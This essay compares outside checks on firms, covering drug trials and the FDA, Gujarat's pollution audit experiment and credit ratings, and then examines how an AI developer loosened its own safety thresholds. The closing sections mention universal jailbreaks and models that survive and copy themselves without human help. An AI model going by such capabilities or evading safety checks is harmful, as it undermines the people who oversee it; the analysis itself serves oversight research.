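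Cochrane found that company-funded trials had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other trials and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 60 out of 100 independently funded trials had favourable results, about 76 out of 100 company-funded trials would. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference, because both 95 per cent confidence intervals are above 1 (1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions). Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. It had too little data to tell whether company-funded trials differed from others in their findings on side effects.

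Sloppy methods don't explain the difference. Company-funded trials did about as well as other trials on reviewers' standard checks for bias, such as whether chance really decided who got the drug, whether too many patients dropped out and whether the report left out some outcomes. They did better on blinding.

Company-funded trials could produce better results without any bias if companies back drugs they expect to work, while public funders prefer questions that nobody can answer yet. That would not explain why the conclusions of company-funded trials matched their own results less often than the conclusions of other trials did. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) also found that, among 370 trials, 51 per cent of those with commercial funding recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice, compared with 16 per cent of those with nonprofit funding.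 The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how well the drug worked and for its side effects.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. Among the most cited trials from 2019 to 2022, 92 per cent of those with only company funding favoured the company's product, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

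### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

The standard checks cover how a company carries out a trial, but the company can gain more from deciding what to test. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), also found that company-funded research was no worse in quality than other research. It suggested that companies compare their drugs with unsuitable treatments and that some trials are never published in journals.

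A drug that is no better than the best existing treatment can still beat a placebo or a weak competitor. Giving the competing drug at too low a dose can make it look ineffective, and too high a dose can make its side effects look worse. In 2006, Heres and colleagues examined trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90 per cent of those funded by companies. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid for them.

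The company also chooses what to measure. Many trials use a *surrogate outcome*, such as a patient's cholesterol level, instead of the outcome patients care about, such as whether they have a heart attack. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but a drug can lower cholesterol more than its competitor without preventing more heart attacks. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports that, of 192 trials comparing cholesterol drugs called statins with each other or with other drugs, 189 reported only surrogates.

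### What the FDA saw and what journals printed

The simplest way to hide a disappointing trial is not to publish it. Outsiders usually can't tell how often this happens because they have no list of all the trials. The FDA has one because companies send it their protocols before the trials start. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants to find out what had happened to 74 trials.

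The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were reported accurately. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 per cent had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

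The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the published trials than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had turned them down. But rejection by journals would not easily explain the 11 trials that changed from negative to positive.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Effect size here is the average difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

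| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The update classified one of the older trials differently, which is why 11 per cent is slightly more than 3 out of 36.) Reporting had improved, with no bias for the two newest drugs. But the sample was small, and more than half of the negative trials were still unpublished or reported misleadingly. In one case, a company combined two negative trials of the drug desvenlafaxine in a single paper and used a different method from the FDA's to account for patients who had dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant, but it would not have been with the FDA's method.

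Another of the newer drugs, vilazodone, had seven trials. The two positive ones appeared in journals and the five negative ones did not. The FDA knew about all seven and still approved the drug, because it usually asked for two convincing trials however many others had failed. This standard becomes easier to meet as a company runs more trials. If a drug does nothing, a trial still has about a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit, so two trials in a row would both succeed only once in 1,600 times. With seven trials, the chance of at least two successes is

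P(at least two of seven) = 1 − 0.975⁷ − 7 × 0.025 × 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.012

or about 1 in 83. That is still a small risk, and antidepressants that work often fail trials because patients on the placebo improve as well. Some of the failed vilazodone trials also used doses that the FDA did not go on to approve. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the difference between journals and the FDA's data almost disappeared.

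### Vioxx

The FDA has the most power over a company before it approves the company's drug. It approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The following year Merck finished a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 people who took it had heart attacks, compared with 4 who took naproxen. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. Nobody could rule this out, because the trial had no placebo group.

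The journal article left out 3 of the 20 heart attacks. Merck stopped counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and the three heart attacks happened after that earlier cutoff. The FDA had the full figures by early 2001, but the label did not include information about the heart risk until April 2002. The FDA could not force Merck to change the label short of withdrawing the drug's approval, so it had to negotiate the wording.

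In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial that Merck had set up to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps showed that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew it that September. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

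Doubt about a drug can delay its approval, which costs the company money, but once the drug is approved, the company earns money from selling it even while the doubt remains. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale.

### Registering trials in advance

The same law tried to deal with missing trials. The United States had opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many researchers ignored it until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance. When the rule took effect in 2005, registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months. The 2007 law made registration compulsory for most drug trials after the earliest phase and required results to appear on the site, normally within a year. Researchers must name their primary outcome when they register, so anyone can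 see if they later replace it. AI developers could register their tests in the same way.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, about when the register opened, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

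Kaplan and Irvin think registration may have stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the main one, the success rate might have looked much as it did before.

But the study can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. David Gordon of the institute suggested that the earlier trials may have picked the "low-hanging fruit", according to Scientific American's *15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings* (2015). The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Success is uncommon in very large trials generally.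 Of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change. Because a public body was the main funder, their study is better evidence about researchers in general than about companies protecting a product.

A broader comparison found a smaller effect. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) covered many treatments, using trials published from 2006 onwards. It compared trials of the same treatment with each other, which removes much of the distortion from changes over time. The odds ratio for a bad outcome, treatment against comparison group, was about 19 per cent lower in trials that had not been registered in advance than in trials that had. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent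 lower to 2 per cent higher, so the result just missed statistical significance. The researchers chose not to add more trials afterwards because the results they had already seen would have influenced that decision. Together, the two studies make it likely that registration reduces bias somewhat, but they don't establish by how much.

Many researchers still don't comply. Of 362 trials published in journals on digestive and liver diseases between 2017 and 2021, 86 per cent had been registered but only 69 per cent had been registered in advance, according to figures in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*. In 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in the Lancet that 41 per cent of trials covered by the American law had posted their results on time and 64 per cent had posted them at all. The law allows daily fines for late results. By 2022 these could have totalled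 more than $5 billion, but Turner and colleagues noted that they had not been collected. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that results for drugs the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 took longer to post, on average, than the legal limit of a year.

In the sample that Dechartres and colleagues used, 34 per cent of company-funded trials were registered in advance, compared with 23 per cent of nonprofit-funded trials. A company that wants the FDA's approval has more to lose by breaking the rules than a university does.

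### Fees, surrogates and single trials

Fees from drug companies cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's drug programme. Since 1992 companies have paid a fee with each application, now more than $4 million for a new drug with clinical data. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it has no other American regulator to apply to, whereas a carmaker in Europe can choose between regulators for a new model. So the fee gives the FDA little reason to approve any particular drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and each time the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including deadlines for its reviews.

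The deadlines may do some harm. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Mulinari and Davis also worry that pressure for speed leaves less time for the kind of close reading the FDA gave Relenza.

*Accelerated approval* weakens the check more directly. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate outcome, on condition that the company later confirms a real benefit. Patients may get a useful drug years earlier, but once the drug is on sale, the company has little reason to hurry to confirm that benefit. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that, after more than five years, 43 per cent of 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs had led to a demonstrated clinical benefit. Those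 approvals came before a December 2022 reform that lets the FDA require the confirming trial to have begun before it approves the drug, as Clinical Trials Arena reported.

Surrogates are common in ordinary approvals too. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were ordinary approvals of new uses, based on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026). (RAPS is a professional society for people who work in the regulation of medical products.)

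The most disputed accelerated approval was for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Biogen stopped two identical trials in 2019 because early data suggested they were unlikely to succeed. When more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at a high dose and the other showed none. The FDA's advisers voted almost unanimously against the drug in November 2020. In June 2021, the FDA approved it because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. European regulators refused to approve it.

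The FDA had therefore changed the measure after seeing the results, and the change favoured the company. According to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, the agency's reviewers did cite some new evidence, from two similar drugs that were still in development. Larger trials later found that both drugs slowed the disease slightly. People still dispute whether this evidence was enough to justify approving aducanumab. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial.

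The typical approval also rests on less evidence than it used to. Kaplan found that from 2017 onwards, new drugs were most often supported by a single study. In December 2026, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* referred to the FDA's "one-trial approval standard". One large trial can be more informative than two small ones, but at the usual level of statistical significance, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

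The FDA sometimes changes its judgement, too. RAPS described a study of 22 applications that the FDA had at first rejected because of doubts about whether the drug worked. In 15 cases the company resolved the doubts with more data or new analyses, but in the other 7 it provided no new information.

### Separating the threshold from the measurement

The antidepressant studies come close to a controlled comparison. The companies, their trials and their interest in the outcome were the same, but 94 per cent of trials appeared successful to readers of medical journals and 51 per cent to the FDA. The FDA had a full list of the trials, the plans written before the results, and the data to check the results. Authority over the standard of proof would not have been enough by itself. The Swedish regulator had that authority when it assessed Relenza, and it still accepted the company's analysis.

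A drug company can run another trial after one fails, but it cannot decide that the drug no longer needs to pass. An AI developer that sets its own thresholds can both rerun a failed test and drop the requirement to pass it. The FDA can lower its standard, and companies can press it to, but they have to persuade an agency whose decisions also apply to their competitors. The FDA also publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, which has let outsiders compare its findings with the results published in journals and learn that its advisers had opposed approving aducanumab.

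## What makes an outside check work

An *outside check* is a limit, test or review that a firm does not control. The FDA and the Swedish regulator were both independent of Relenza's maker, but only the FDA rejected the company's analysis of complications. How well an outside check works depends on who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, whether it can publish its findings, and whether its conclusions have any consequences.

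The label "third-party" means only that the checker belongs to a different organisation, so it doesn't guarantee an effective check. The testing companies that carmakers hire are third parties, and so are the evaluators that AI developers invite in. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets.

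### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the rules required the board to recertify audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

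But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued under the old one.

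Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

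Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the readings of both groups of auditors with independent readings. The table gives approximate figures for eight pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
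| New system | 67% | 62% |

The old system's auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points, and the new system's by about 5. For soot and dust from boilers, the old system's auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. Back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying only to please a client would have no reason to hide a very good result, so some auditors were probably writing down a plausible number to avoid the cost of measuring.

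Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest or more skilled auditors.

### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution again. Plants in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is substantial, because one standard deviation was several times the legal limit for some pollutants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. But they had good reason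 to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if an audit was accurate. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in less than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when pollution was above ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed the behaviour of plants that expected the board to act on them.

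Manufacturers had earlier gone to court to end the audits, complaining that the board never used the reports. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the board to start using the reports.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Under the new system, auditors reported much more pollution once they were paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work. And if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to invent the readings.

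About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and the most polluting plants may have been the least likely to submit one. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors. The board extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now assigns the auditors, and companies pay a fixed fee.

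### Credit ratings in the 1970s

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

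Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did, on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year.

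This comparison isolates the effect of payment unusually well. S&P was a third party, separate from the issuers, both before and after 1974. If the economy or the bonds themselves had changed, Moody's ratings should have changed too. Jiang and colleagues also report in the published version that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. But the study cannot fully separate the effect of payment from that of choice, because an issuer that pays an agency also gains bargaining power over it.

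A more favourable explanation for the higher ratings is that they reflect better information, since an issuer with a contract may tell the agency more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same two switches and found that the agencies that charged issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits.

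Both studies could be right, since ratings, like banks' risk weights, can rank borrowers well and still be too generous overall. But Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often, so better information doesn't explain their higher ratings. Investors seemed to notice, since they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

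Bonsall's result still raises a design problem, because a checker that depends on the firm's goodwill to see confidential information may become less well informed as it becomes more independent. Embedded assessors at AI companies, who get access similar to an employee's, face the same problem when the company can decide whether to invite them back. One solution is to give the checker a legal right to the information.

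A checker's owners can also influence it. The investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two firms had important investments.

### India's national audit rules

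India adopted random assignment nationally in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued its Environment Audit Rules. The rules show how a check can be strong on one property and weak on others.

The rules require random assignment of auditors, but another clause refers to audits that a company assigns, and it is unclear how to reconcile the two. The rules leave the audit fee to later guidelines. Auditors may enter a site, take samples and demand documents, but only in audits that a government body has assigned to them.

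Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, and the ministry can bar those who disclose it without permission. Two law students point out in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* that the rules don't require anyone to publish audit reports. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, which the students think leaves the audits without authority. Letting the official's report prevail could help if the official has measured the pollution again, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. But an official who has measured nothing could overrule an unwelcome report, and the auditor would not be free to tell anyone.

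### Limits that ignore the firm's own figures

Regulators in banking, cars and drugs have tried three kinds of fix: limits that don't depend on the firm's own figures, independent measurement in real use, and commitments that a firm makes before it knows the results.

The leverage ratio and the output floor for banks are limits of the first family. The floor overrides a bank's own figures only when they fall below it. Such limits are easy to enforce because nobody has to work out whether the firm's estimate is right. Their main drawback is the burden they place on firms that really are safe.

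Suppose three firms have true risks of 40, 60 and 100, each reports half its true risk, and each must hold a reserve equal to the risk it reports. If a regulator who distrusts the reports sets a minimum reserve of 50, all three firms hold 50, which is 10 too much for the safest firm, 10 too little for the middle one and 50 too little for the riskiest. Raising the minimum to 70 reduces the riskiest firm's shortfall to 30, but the safest firm now holds 30 too much and the middle one 10 too much. Under either minimum, the safest firm would hold the same reserve if it had reported honestly, and it can't lower that reserve by becoming safer.

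A firm that cannot get around a limit by changing its own risk estimate has more reason to lobby for a weaker limit, or for delays and exceptions like those in the EU's output floor.

Regulators can also replace the firm's figure with someone else's, but whoever produces the new figure then faces the pressure to bias it. Some financial rules let investors hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, so an investor who wants a risky bond with a high yield benefits if its rating is too generous. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Going back to the 1960s system, in which investors paid for ratings, would therefore not remove all the bias.

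### Independent measurement in real use

Back-checks and on-road emissions tests measure what a firm's plant or product does in ordinary use. They spare safe firms the cost of a crude limit, but someone has to pay for skilled people and equipment. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the total cost of the Gujarat reform, including what plants spent on pollution control, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

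Random sampling keeps the cost down. If an auditor invents a reading at each of ten plants, and each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one false reading gets a back-check is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

An auditor who invents only one reading has an 80 per cent chance of escaping detection. Sampling therefore deters habitual cheating much better than it deters a single invented reading, and it offers less protection when a firm makes only a few important measurements a year.

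Where the checkers look also matters. The same researchers tested extra government inspections in Gujarat. According to a summary of the research grant on Grantome, the inspections led to some improvements, but at a high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

Firms adapt to independent measurement as well. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. This is one reason the back-checks had to be a surprise. The car industry's experience suggests that a new test can sharply reduce the gap between test results and real-world performance, but that the gap can grow again. Mählmann's results suggest that long relationships between firms and their checkers are another danger. Changing checkers frequently reduces that danger but loses what they have learned about the firm. For complicated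 work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years at a time.

Government bodies that check AI developers can lose their independence too. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office.

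### Commitments fixed before the results

A firm can commit to a test and a way of judging the result before it has any data, as drug companies do when they register a trial. This costs little money. The main drawback is that the firm may discover a real fault in its test and then have to choose between using a bad test and looking dishonest by changing it. Having a neutral party approve changes, a role the FDA plays, reduces this problem. A practice run also helps. In Gujarat, the researchers applied their formula for paying auditors for accuracy to the previous year's readings, so auditors could see how it worked before it affected their pay.

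Companies can weaken such commitments without breaking them. A company can run a test privately and register it only once it expects to pass. It can also write a plan so vague that almost any good result counts as success. If the plan lets the company choose among ten independent outcomes, a useless drug's chance of success in one trial rises from 2.5 to 22 per cent. A register also does little if nobody compares the plans with the results or penalises companies that ignore the rules.

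### The repairs compared

The table classifies the main repairs by family and by the five properties. The European Central Bank's inspections fit the measurement family only loosely, because the inspectors examined the banks' models instead of waiting to see which loans defaulted. The FDA's re-analysis belongs to two families, because the agency does its own calculations but checks them against a plan the company wrote in advance.

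| Repair | Family | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | What outsiders can see | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output floor and leverage ratio | Limit | Nobody, since a formula applies | No checker to pay | Size and type of loans | The formula | More capital if the bank is below the limit |
| Inspection of banks' models | Measurement | Supervisor | Banks, through compulsory fees | Models and data, on site | Combined results | Supervisor can require more capital |
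| On-road emissions tests | Measurement | Carmaker, from a recognised list | Carmaker | Exhaust in normal traffic | Anyone with the equipment can repeat the test | No approval if the car fails |
| Fuel meters in cars | Measurement | Nobody, since the law requires a meter | Carmaker | Fuel used and distance driven | Published data | Nothing yet |
| Trial registration | Commitment | Nobody, since anyone can compare plan and result | Company or other sponsor | The plan and main outcome | The public register | Fines, uncollected as of 2022 |
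| FDA re-analysis of trial data | Commitment and measurement | The law | Mostly drug companies | Data on each patient | Reviews of approved drugs | Refusal or a narrower label |

A check that is weak on one property can make up for it by being strong on another. Carmakers choose and pay the companies that run their road tests, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But a motoring club or a university can buy the same car and repeat the test, so a false result is much easier to expose than in Gujarat, where nobody outside the plants could easily repeat an auditor's reading. Fuel meters have the opposite weakness, since they produce excellent public data but a carmaker loses nothing if the gap grows.

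Who pays for a check seems to matter less than whether the firm being checked can withhold the money. Gujarat's plants now pay for their own audits again, but they owe the same fee whatever the auditor finds and cannot switch to a more lenient one. The same is true of drug companies that apply to the FDA. The issuers who began paying S&P for ratings in 1974, however, could switch to a more lenient agency.

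## Changes AI developers have made to their own thresholds

A safety framework commits an AI developer before it knows the results, much as registering a drug trial commits a drug company, but the developer can rewrite its framework without anyone else's consent. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023. OpenAI rewrote its own in April 2025 and announced another revision in August 2026.

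A developer can also keep a threshold the same but require less of itself when a model crosses it. This can save as much money as raising the threshold, so the four questions about drift apply too.

### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's original policy required a full round of tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the delay had let staff improve their elicitation. It also argued that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

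The same update removed a safety buffer. Anthropic's tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in *effective compute* away from a threshold. (Effective compute counts better training methods as well as computing power.) Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and replaced the rule with a general requirement to estimate how further training would affect test results.

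Both changes came after Anthropic had broken the rule they changed, and both made its work easier. Anthropic's reasons concerned the quality of the tests, not the level of risk. But a three-day breach is trivial, and rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities. The update also tightened one rule by requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. I think the longer interval is mild drift at most.

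Anthropic also downgraded a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. Previously, reaching it would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. After the change, it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. The company said it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it first considered, needed the stronger safeguards. The change could be recalibration, but in its explanation Anthropic described a change of opinion and cited no new evidence.

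The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. It narrowed the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Among dishonest employees, the standard had made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, whom it did not require Anthropic to protect against. The revision widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

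Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards on any question) than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards and the company can't get the model back. Anthropic narrowed the standard in its own favour just before it had to comply, and gave no new evidence that insiders had become less dangerous. This looks like drift in the safeguards rather than in the threshold.

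### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a promise made in the previous version (2025). Anthropic had promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This change probably mattered more than the longer testing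 interval, because careless competitors are more common than such emergencies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as its own commitment, while the stronger security needed to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became an industry recommendation. Anthropic also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without explaining why.

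In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected, so a model could come close to one without anyone being sure whether it had crossed it. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic had promised for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a US research institute, had described the highest security level it defined as "currently not possible".

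The main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that companies have an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold when doing so is costly. If crossing it means a pause that would lose the company billions of dollars in sales, staff will look hard for faults in any test that suggests a crossing. They can be frank if crossing it only requires them to write a report, but such a threshold also protects people less. Colliard's model of banks has a similar trade-off.

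None of these reasons is evidence that Anthropic's models had become less dangerous. The change favoured the company and came as its models were approaching the higher thresholds. It was drift by the definition used here, even though Anthropic announced it and had a serious argument for it.

GovAI's reviewers asked instead whether the new policy was better than the alternatives. Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they expected less public reaction to a report that called the risk unacceptable but justified a release anyway. They became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

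Williams and Freund also valued two new requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers its overall level of risk, including risk from some models it uses only internally. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals. But Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

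Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company judged one of its roadmap goals complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the participants in its public reward programme.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, although it no longer had a commitment to do so (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would limit the speed of AI development, but still considered a halt to development infeasible and undesirable (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic's earlier promise to pause covered training as well as release,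 whereas the company now decides what to pause and when to start again.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's policy also has thresholds for AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. Such systems could speed up progress until people can no longer manage the risks. The table gives the main versions of the thresholds' wording.

| Version | Wording | What a model could do without crossing |
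|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), lower threshold | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Most of a junior researcher's job, if it still needed a person for the rest |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), higher threshold | "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | All of a junior researcher's job, if progress did not speed up dramatically |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | All of a junior researcher's job, while making progress 1.9 times as fast |
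| 3.4 (July 2026) | "double the rate of progress" against two baselines, or replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Most of the senior researchers' work as well, if progress was less than twice as fast as either baseline |

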